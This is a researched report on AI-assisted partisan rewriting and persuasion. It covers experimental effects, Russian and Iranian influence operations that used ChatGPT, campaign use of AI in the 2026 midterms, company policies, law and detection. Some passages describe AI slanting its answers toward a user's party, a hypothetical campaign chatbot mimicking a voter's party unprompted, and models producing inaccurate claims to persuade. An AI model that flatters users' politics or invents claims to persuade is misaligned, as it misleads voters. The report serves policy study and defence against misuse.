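Whether a model is told to persuade also matters. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people who discussed a topic with a model were 3.5 percentage points more likely to end up sharing its position than people who had no conversation. The effect came from models instructed to argue for a side, and models that simply discussed the topic produced no detectable shift. This makes the slight Democratic lean of some ordinary chatbot text less worrying as a source of persuasion.

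### Style against content

If a message persuades people through the amount of information it contains, faithful slant transfer can do little to make it more persuasive, because the rewrite can't add facts. A rewrite that adds claims is likely to be more persuasive.

Other results from the 2026 experiments also suggest that content matters more than style. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Emphatic wording didn't explain the AI's advantage either, since the AI used fewer words like "completely" and "definitely" than the humans did. In the earlier UK experiments, prompting the model to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive.

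The claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the UK experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to supply information cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the 2026 experiments, people were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with changes of opinion. However, when the UK researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when it had ordinary instructions to inform.

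Party style could still make a message more persuasive. No experiment here gave people identical claims in their own party's wording, the other party's and neutral wording, and then measured their opinions. Style might also help by getting people to read the message and encounter its arguments. Feroz and Kunst's reframed headlines made conservatives more open to a liberal article's perspective.

Even without data about a voter, a model can tailor a conversation to some extent, for example by answering the voter's worry that a policy sounds expensive. The 0.43 points measure what personal information adds beyond this, so they may understate how much it helps to address a person's particular concerns. But this kind of tailoring changes the arguments and doesn't require the model to sound like a Republican or a Democrat.

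### What is 0.43 points worth?

Suppose a campaign contacts 10 million voters and 1% of them, or 100,000 people, have a full conversation with its chatbot about one policy. Their opinions follow a bell curve centred on 50, the midpoint between opposing and supporting the policy, with a standard deviation of 30 points. These figures are invented, but the 8.5-point effect and the 0.43-point gain come from the UK experiments. In those experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so the example assumes that 40% of both the effect and the gain remains.

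| | Ordinary conversation | Extra from tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift immediately | 8.5 points | 0.43 points |
| Average shift after a month | 3.4 points | 0.17 points |
| People who have moved from opposing to supporting | about 4,500 | about 230 |
| Votes switched, if 1 in 20 of them changes candidate | about 225 | about 11 |

The number of people in the third row depends on how many were close to the midpoint, because most people move a little without changing sides. A strong opponent who goes from 10 to 13.4 still opposes the policy. The fourth row is based on a guess that 1 in 20 would switch their vote, since people rarely choose a candidate because of a single policy. If 1 in 5 switched, tailoring would add about 46 votes.

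Eleven switched votes would change the margin between two candidates by 22, which could decide a local election but hardly ever a national one. The campaign could gain about as much by getting 5% more people to talk to the chatbot. That comparison doesn't depend on the invented numbers, since 0.43 is about 5% of 8.5.

There is little evidence on whether changes in opinion lead to changes in votes. Argyle and colleagues found that their messages made people more willing to support an imaginary candidate who held the relevant view, by about as much as opinions had changed. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes experiments during election campaigns in the US, Canada and Poland, in which conversations with AI changed people's preferences between real candidates more than traditional video ads did. Both results concern what people said they would do,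 and the Associated Press's change of wording shows that opinions can shift without any detectable change in votes.

The effects also continue to fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before they vote, or repeatedly. The researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

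### Attention, rivals and cheap messages

Simon argues that being persuasive is the easy part for AI, while getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Participants in the experiments were paid, and the 2026 conversations on policy typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters will spend that long discussing tuition fees with a campaign's chatbot without being paid, so the 1% in the example above may be too high.

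A short message takes less effort to read than a conversation takes to hold, but it is also less persuasive. In the UK experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, about 3 points less than a conversation with the same model. The participants had also agreed to read the message. People who receive the same text on a phone have everything else on the screen to distract them, and many will delete it unread. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that, for online content in general, the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each of them.

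Rival campaigns can use the same tools. If both sides hold equally persuasive conversations with the same voters, much of the effect should cancel out. Tailoring wouldn't give one side an advantage for long, because the other could easily copy it, although even a small advantage could matter more when the sides are otherwise equal. An imbalance is more likely if one side has a better model, more money to reach voters, or a developer that refuses to let its models be used to argue the other side's case.

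The best reply to these doubts is that AI makes persuasion cheap. Tailoring a message costs almost nothing extra, so a campaign has little reason to turn down even a 0.43-point gain. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. For a million dollars, a campaign could persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters with a model, compared with 10,000 by traditional methods. This substantial gain would come from cheaper persuasion in general, so it would exist even if every voter got the same arguments.

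Campaigns can also use a language model to write many versions of a message and keep only the best. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had it choose from at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.32 points to the effect of two open models, over five times the average gain from personal data. For the stronger commercial models, it added only 0.63 points. A campaign could apply the same method to party wording by testing hundreds of rewrites on real Republicans and Democrats. If a partisan style has a larger effect than these experiments have found, such testing will probably reveal it.

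## Who has used partisan rewriting, and for what?

The clearest recorded cases of partisan rewriting come from Russian-linked websites, whose operators copied news articles and used a language model to change the articles' slant. Other propagandists and ordinary election campaigns mostly use language models to write new text or do office work. The researchers who developed slant transfer intended it for other uses.

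### What did researchers intend and fear?

Prabhumoye and colleagues chose political slant partly because they thought changing it could help people hide their personal traits online, either for safety or to avoid the pressure of being judged by a stereotype. They also thought it could help developers produce balanced training data for language software, which often works worse for some groups than for others. The 2018 paper's examples of unequal software involve dialect, gender and regional accents, but not political party. YouTube's automatic captions, for instance, made more errors for women and for speakers from Scotland.

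The 2018 system suited neither purpose well. People who want to hide their politics want readers to be unable to guess, but the system tried to make readers guess wrong. If it makes every Democrat sound Republican and vice versa, anyone who knows that a writer used it can reverse the guess. Anonymity would require both parties' comments to come out sounding the same. Using the system's output as training data would pass on mistakes such as turning opposition to bigotry into a demand to repeal Obamacare. Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Text Style Transfer*, found surprisingly few projects that used style transfer to produce extra training text, although the technique is popular for images.

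Hu and colleagues warn in their survey that slant transfer could help social bots (automated accounts) advocate political ideas and manipulate public opinion. They also recommend rewriting marketing messages in whichever persuasive style best suits each user's profile, a commercial use that is hard to tell apart from the one they warn about.

In their 2021 paper on weakening style words, Lee and colleagues worry that someone could change the political stance of a person's words and use the result as fake news. They suggest fact-checking as a partial remedy. Fact-checking would help with an invented vote or statistic, but a sentence like "we will be praying for trump" contains no factual claim to check, even when it is attributed to someone who never said it.

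Rewriting is much more useful for faking a statement than for running a bot. A convincing fake may well start from something the person really said. A bot has no original message to preserve, so any modern chatbot can write its slanted text from scratch. This is probably why so few of the recorded cases involve slant transfer in the strict sense.

### News articles with a new slant

DC Weekly was a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In 2023 its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles taken from other publications. Some articles went online with traces of the instructions still in the text, so the change of slant was clearly deliberate. The operators wanted Republicans and Russia to look good, and Democrats and support for Ukraine to look bad. This partisan rewriting goes beyond slant transfer, because making an article favour one side also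 changes its stance.

In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) compared the site's output before and after it adopted AI. With AI, the operators published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

More articles don't necessarily bring more readers. DC Weekly's best-known story, which reached members of the US Congress, falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid. That story was invented, not rewritten from a news report. The rewritten articles probably mattered mostly as filler that made the site look like a working newspaper.

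In 2024 the security company Recorded Future described a wider Russian-linked network, which it named CopyCop. Its operators also used language models to copy articles from mainstream outlets and give them a partisan slant.

### An operation with two party voices

An Iranian operation known as Storm-2035 used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments about the US presidential election, the war in Gaza and Israel's presence at the Olympics. Some of this material was for American progressives and some for conservatives, according to OPB's *OpenAI says Iranian group using ChatGPT tried to sow division* (2024). OpenAI banned the operation's accounts in August 2024, as it announced in *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024). OpenAI's later case study, *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), links the operation to five websites, one Instagram account and more than a dozen fake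 personas on X.

An operation that wants to divide people can write a different message for each side, which isn't slant transfer. Most of the Iranian material seems to have been new text of this kind. The operators also had ChatGPT rewrite some comments by other social media users, but it isn't clear whether the rewrites changed which party a comment favored. They may only have disguised where the comment came from.

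Hardly anyone seems to have read the rewritten text. OpenAI found no sign of a meaningful audience, and Gizmodo reported that the X posts in the company's screenshots had between 8 and 207 views and almost no likes.

The year after the bans, OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reported another set of accounts, probably linked to the same group. The accounts produced batches of short comments on American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics for fake local residents to post.

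### False fronts in 2026

Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 got further, but partisan style seems to have contributed little. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian operation that secretly ran a research centre in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented journalists.

The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that they also used it to fake leaked documents. Local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for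 Russians, seem to have produced much of the centre's published material. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-step scale of how far an operation spreads, and had never disrupted one at that level before.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian operators used seven fake journalists and placed nearly 100 articles. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these appeared to attract little attention. More broadly, OpenAI found that campaigns to place false stories in established media reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

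Neither operation looks like slant transfer. The operators needed a believable author and an editor willing to print a false story, and sounding like a Republican or a Democrat would have helped little with readers in Bolivia.

The company's other 2026 reports are similar. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts linked to a Russian content farm called Rybar, whose work included translation. *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the US. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that Russian accounts had been promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. In these cases the deception is about who is speaking, and a fake name or institution can achieve that without changing the style of the text.

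All these reports cover only what one company caught on its own service, and that company often judged how far the operations had spread. Somebody who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record with the company. Partisan rewriting could therefore be more common than the published cases suggest, especially since a successfully rewritten comment looks like an ordinary one.

### Campaigning in the 2026 midterms

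Some American campaigns used language models openly, and many more did so quietly. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes a Washington Post investigation of campaign finance filings, which found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. Around 30 parties and political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections) had also paid the company. The biggest spender, the Republican National Committee, had paid only about $9,700.

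These filings are a poor measure of how many campaigns use AI. The 39 candidates are at most about 4% of those running, since 470 seats in Congress were up for election and most had at least two candidates. Yet 57% of the consultants in a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants said they used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. Consultants also told the Post that the filings understate the use of AI to write messages for voters.

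It is less clear what they use it for. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, told the Post that people mostly use AI to write emails, advertisements and scripts, but don't admit it. One reason not to admit it is that studies have found voters trust a message less when they know AI wrote it. The consultants' survey, however, found that consultants mainly used AI for internal tasks. In the filings, two candidates said they had used the OpenAI subscription for advertising, which OpenAI's rules forbid. Another disclosed using AI to draft and personalise messages or to create synthetic media.

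Republicans adopted the technology faster than Democrats. In April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Republican strategists were using AI to follow opinion on social media and to simulate how voters would react to events such as the Iran war. The Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allowed Google's Gemini for tasks such as coding and data analysis. The simulations may not help Republicans much with wording, since the simulated readers in Feroz and Kunst's headline experiments were poor predictors of how real readers reacted.

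By October, some campaigns in both Republican and Democratic areas had moved on to AI conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in heavily Republican West Virginia. Parsi told CBS that he was "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used chatbots to text voters because he wanted people to feel that someone was listening to them. Campaigns load these chatbots with approved material and tell them how to engage voters. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what people care about. Some campaigns also use chatbots to try to change people's minds.

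A Democrat texting voters in West Virginia might gain from sounding more Republican. A chatbot texting for the campaign could start to do this partway through a conversation, after a voter mentions hunting or church, even if no one on the campaign had asked it to. This wouldn't be slant transfer in the strict sense, because each reply is new and has no original to compare it with, but the effect on the voter could be much the same.

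### How often do campaigns write separate versions for each party?

Nobody seems to have counted how often campaigns use partisan rewriting. Campaign finance filings record payments to AI companies, but not what a campaign asked a model to write. Most of the messages go to private phones and inboxes, so outsiders can't easily compare them. To measure the practice, researchers would need many Republicans, Democrats and independents to share the messages they received from the same campaign. They could then look for messages that make the same request in different partisan styles.

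Campaigns may use partisan rewriting less than the technology allows. They send fundraising requests and voting reminders mainly to their own supporters, so one party's voice is enough. A second version would be useful only for persuading other people, and experiments so far suggest it would add little.

Sorting voters is also much older than language models. *You like Ike* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports on a Harvard event where Sara Fagen, a data consultant who worked on George W. Bush's 2004 campaign, explained how that campaign predicted which individuals would support Bush and which it needed to persuade. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign took the approach further. Until recently, writing a separate message for every small group would have taken too many people. Fagen expects that campaigns will eventually be able to send 20 million voters "20 million different campaigns", though probably not by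 2028. She works in the business, but her forecast at least suggests that such campaigns weren't normal in 2026.

### Can rewriting hide a person's politics?

Some people don't want an employer or a government to guess their party from their posts. Mukherjee and colleagues describe several methods for disguising who wrote a text, which could protect people such as whistleblowers and dissidents. One method paraphrases a text in many ways and keeps the version least like the author's usual style. Another picks out the text's keywords and requires every rewrite to include them, so that less of the meaning is lost.

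These methods hide who wrote a text, but hiding the author's party may be harder. A program can remove "god bless" from a comment about a church, but the comment will still be about religion, one of the subjects that reveal a writer's party. Rewriting a new post also helps little if hundreds of old ones are still online.

Some Republicans may be getting a little of this protection by accident. Classifiers labelled more writers as Democrats after a chatbot had polished their text, a shift that does not help Democrats hide their affiliation.

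### Softening hostile posts

Rewriting can also make a political argument less unpleasant. Mukherjee and colleagues describe systems that learned to do this from pairs of toxic and civil sentences, and a proposal to show commenters a politer version of an offensive comment before they post it. This use seems sensible because commenters can reject a rewrite that misses their point.

There is some evidence that suggested edits can change how people write. In a controlled trial that the survey mentions, a system that rewrote replies in mental health conversations made them almost 20% more empathetic. But people offering support presumably want to sound kind, while someone in a political argument may want to be rude.

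Softening a sentence can change its meaning, as slant transfer can. In one of the survey's sample rewrites, the original contains an insult and the claim that "it's not that difficult". The softened version reads "it's not as simple as you thought", which is the opposite claim. In another, the description of a woman as "hysterical and overly emotional" is replaced with one of her expressing her emotions "openly and passionately", which turns criticism into something close to praise.

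Hostility can also be useful information. If a candidate writes an abusive post about immigrants, voters may want to know, and a program that makes the post polite helps the candidate more than the voters.

### Testing software and reading the other side's news

A social media company could use slant transfer to check whether its moderation software treats the parties equally. It would produce a Republican-sounding and a Democratic-sounding version of each complaint in a sample, then see whether the software removes one party's versions more often. The two versions must make the same complaint, because otherwise the software might be responding correctly to a difference in content. A person would have to check each pair, but a few hundred pairs might be enough for a useful test.

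Rewriting could also help people read news from the other side. Researchers have built systems for this general purpose, including one described in the survey by Mukherjee and colleagues that makes subjective text more neutral. The best evidence that it might work for politics is the MSNBC experiment, in which reframed headlines made conservatives slightly more trusting and more open to the channel's perspective.

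This is much more likely to benefit readers if they know about it. A conservative who asks for a calmer version of an MSNBC article, and can open the original next to it, can engage with an unfamiliar argument more easily and check whether the program changed any facts. If MSNBC showed the calmer version only to conservatives and didn't tell them, they could think the channel was friendlier to their side than it is.

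## What restrains the misuse of partisan rewriting?

Very little restrains a campaign or news outlet that puts a true message into another party's style and publishes it under its own name. Most existing rules cover lying, impersonating someone, or faking a person's face or voice, and partisan rewriting requires none of these. They are more useful against operations like DC Weekly, which changed the slant and also hid who was speaking.

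### Why does fact-checking find so little?

Lee and colleagues propose fact-checking as a remedy but admit in the same paper that it isn't "the fundamental solution". They still expect it to filter out some misleading political text. But fact-checking can't flag the term "death tax", or an article that keeps every true sentence and moves the unwelcome ones to the end.

An audit of ChatGPT found a small amount of this kind of slant. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts just before the midterms, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then rated each answer's slant without knowing which setting had produced it.

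With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The sources and tone hardly differed, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. A fact-checker could easily find nothing to correct in them. Penalties for users wouldn't apply either, because no user had asked for the slant.

Deliberate misuse is also hard for a company to spot from a single request. A speechwriter, a student and the operator of fifty fake accounts might all ask a chatbot to make a letter sound more natural to conservatives. The third request is a misuse because of what the operator does with the letter afterwards, which the company usually can't see.

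### What do the AI companies forbid?

OpenAI and Anthropic began with similar rules, which have since diverged. Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI didn't allow people to build applications for political campaigning, because it didn't yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. Anthropic (2024) prohibited using its model Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* still broadly bans campaign messages at scale, including messages written for individuals or groups of voters, even if a person checks them before they go out. It also forbids using ChatGPT to decide which voter should get which message. The ban covers adapted text as well as new text, so a campaign can't turn one email into Republican and Democratic versions for distribution, even if both are faithful to the original. The campaign can ask for help editing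 a speech that a person will give.

Anthropic has loosened its rules twice. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) ended the general ban on campaign content after users said the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It kept a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since removed that clause too. The change took effect on November 12, nine days after the midterms.

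The current version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, focuses on deception. Its sections on elections and deceptive campaigns do not prohibit a campaign that identifies itself from sending true but differently worded messages to each party's supporters. The privacy rules may, however, limit what data the campaign can use.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a candidate's speech for a Republican audience | allowed | allowed |
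| Sending each party's supporters a different version of an email | banned | no specific ban if the sponsor and claims are honest |
| Running a chatbot that texts voters for a campaign | banned | banned if it hides that it is artificial |
| Posting as fake local residents from both parties | banned | banned |

Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI, as revised in December 2024, is closer to Anthropic's. It forbids misleading people about democratic processes but has no general ban on campaign messages. Google restricts targeting mainly in its advertising business. In 2020 it stopped letting American election advertisers target people by political leaning. They could still target by age, gender, rough location and the subject of the page.

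### Do the company rules work?

These rules are hard to evaluate because the companies do most of the measuring. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. The two Anthropic models tested responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. In longer conversations that simulated influence operations, they scored 94% and 90%.

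Those scores are good, but the test uses requests that look clearly harmful or clearly legitimate. The legitimate ones include requests to create campaign content, and a request to reword a true comment would look just as innocent.

Actual misuse also looks rare in Anthropic's figures. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of conversations in a one-week sample broke its election rules, or about five out of 250,000. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that misuse remained rare through the election, even though on Election Day more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting.

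But Anthropic can only count the misuse it recognises, and the share of conversations involving misuse is a poor measure of harm, since one operator can fill a whole website. Anthropic says in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it has seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The rules didn't stop these users from starting, but they gave Anthropic grounds to act once it found them.

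OpenAI's stricter ban also has gaps, since two congressional candidates openly reported using their subscriptions for advertising. Company rules do little to stop someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

### European law

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It covers messages from parties and candidates, and paid messages designed to influence a vote, whatever their wording, so it also covers rewritten text. Each message must carry a label saying who paid for it.

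The regulation also lets advertisers use personal data to target political ads online only if they collected the data from the person targeted and got that person's separate, explicit consent. Even with consent, they can't profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions. A party therefore can't legally work out which social media users lean right and show them a version of its ad written in a right-wing style.

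A campaign can still run one version in a farming magazine and another in a student newspaper, which requires no personal data. The regulation also does not cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and a fake local resident's posts look exactly like such opinions.

Google and Meta responded by ending all political advertising on their services in the EU. This stops honest ads as well as tailored ones, and makes it hard to tell whether the targeting limits alone would have worked.

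The EU's AI Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so their developers must assess the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. This would probably cover a chatbot built to win over voters, but a general chatbot that someone asks to reword an email is harder to classify because its developer didn't intend it for elections. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027.

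The Act's labelling rules did start in August 2026. Providers must mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it, although the rules allow a few extra months for existing systems. Anyone who publishes such text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it.

Both rules have exceptions that fit partisan rewriting well. Publishers don't have to disclose anything if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, which a campaign could easily arrange. Providers don't have to mark the output if the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the meaning of the input. Slant transfer is supposed to keep the meaning, so the better a rewrite does this, the stronger the case for leaving it unmarked. A rewrite that changed "protect planned parenthood" to "defund planned parenthood" would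 need the mark.

### American law and free speech

More than half of American states have passed laws on AI in political messages, but most of these laws deal with faked images, video and sound rather than text. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI supports a federal bill against knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about candidates. That bill is also about images and sound, and it wouldn't affect a true statement rewritten in a new style.

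A 2018 California law does cover text. It forbids using a bot to influence someone's vote while misleading them about its artificial identity. But it applies to automated accounts, so it wouldn't cover a person who copies a chatbot's text and posts it by hand.

Any law that went much further would conflict with the First Amendment, which gives political speech especially strong protection. A law that stopped Democrats from writing like Republicans would almost certainly fail. The Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995, so even hiding the author's name has some protection. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down, on free-speech grounds, a California law against deceptive AI election content. The harm from deceptive fakes is easier to show than the harm from a change of tone. Rules that make advertisers say who paid have done better in court, and the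 Supreme Court upheld some in 2010.

### Does an AI label weaken a message?

The best-known experiment on AI labels found no detectable effect on persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some readers that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. The labels didn't significantly change that figure or how accurate readers thought the message was, even though over 90% of readers who saw a label believed it.

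This fits the evidence that messages persuade mainly through the information they contain, because a good argument is no worse for being written by a machine. It also suggests that people can trust AI-written messages less in general and still change their minds when they read one.

These messages weren't partisan rewrites, though. A label like "a program reworded this to sound like your party" would reveal much more than "AI wrote this", and nobody seems to have tested one. The nearest evidence isn't encouraging, since warning readers that an ad had been tailored to them didn't remove the advantage of tailoring.

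Labels could also reduce trust in elections. Christoffersen (2026), in *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 1,000 American adults during the 2024 presidential election and another 1,000 after it. People who thought they had seen more AI-made campaign material had less confidence in election results. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust elections may be quicker to suspect AI. But if seeing such material does lower confidence, labeling every lightly edited email could make people more suspicious of elections without making the emails less persuasive.

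### Do voters punish campaigns that use AI?

Campaigns might hold back from misusing AI if it lost them support, but it doesn't seem to lose them much. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) found that Americans dislike AI in campaigns, especially when it is used to deceive. Yet they found no significant drop in favourability for a party that used AI deceptively, whether among its supporters, its opponents or independents. Instead, people became more likely to support strict AI regulation, including a ban on developing AI at all.

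Party loyalty also affects these judgements. The University at Albany's *Study: Partisan Ties Shape How Voters View Campaign AI* (2026) describes research by Seulki Lee-Geiller on how voters' views of election fairness and trust depend on which party they believe is using AI. If voters are more forgiving of their own side, as seems likely, most of the anger will come from people who wouldn't have voted for the campaign anyway.

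Professional norms may restrain misuse slightly more. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that only 20% of Republican consultants, 11% of Democratic ones and 6% of nonpartisan ones think it is ethical to make an entire ad with AI without telling the public. But rewording an email is a much smaller use of AI than making an entire ad, and consultants may well see no need to disclose it. A survey by the newsletter Anchor Change found that campaign professionals disclose their use of AI less than voters would like.

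### Can anyone detect it?

Detectors of AI-written text are least reliable on short texts, and political comments are short. Even a fairly accurate detector would cause problems if most comments were real. Suppose a senator's page receives 100,000 comments, of which 1,000 come from a covert operation using AI. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 900 fake comments and 4,950 real ones. About 85% of the people it accused would be innocent. (These numbers are invented.)

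A correct result wouldn't prove misuse either, because many honest people use chatbots to tidy up their writing. Marks of origin don't help much yet, since OpenAI adds invisible watermarks to its images and is previewing a public tool to check for them, but its election plans describe nothing similar for text.

Looking for coordination is more promising. Platforms can check whether supposedly unrelated accounts behave like a single operation, and AI companies can check whether one customer is writing for many personas. Neither check depends on which party the accounts imitate or whether their claims are true. These checks work only against people who pretend to be many people, so they wouldn't catch a campaign that openly sends different versions of its own message.

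### Should tailored messages be restricted?

The main case for restricting partisan rewrites is that they are private. If a candidate sends Republicans a message about praying for the country and Democrats one about fighting for it, neither group sees the other's message. A voter who saw both might reasonably feel misled, even if every word was true.

There is also a case for caution. OpenAI says its limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt, and a company can relax a ban more easily than it can take away a tool that every campaign relies on. A ban on separate versions is easier to enforce than a ban on deception, because a company can see a request for fifty versions of an email but not the campaign's reason for it.

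One argument against banning tailored political messages is that politicians have always spoken differently to farmers and to trade unionists. Another is that the measured gain from tailoring is under half a point on a 100-point scale, so a ban would prevent little persuasion. It would mostly burden honest campaigns, especially small ones that can't pay writers, while covert operations would switch to open models. A ban would also be hard to apply consistently. OpenAI allows translation and everyday writing but bans messages tailored to particular groups, and a Spanish version of an email for Spanish-speaking voters could count as either a translation or a tailored message.

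The case against restricting wording seems stronger, because nobody can reliably separate partisan rewriting from ordinary editing and the measured harm is small. Private messages are a more serious worry, but publishing them would address it better than banning them. The EU regulation already provides for a public archive of online political ads. An archive that also held every version of a campaign's mass emails and texts would let journalists compare what each party's supporters had received. American courts might accept such an archive more readily than a ban, since they have upheld other disclosure rules. Covert operators would ignore it, so platforms and AI companies would still have to find their fake accounts.
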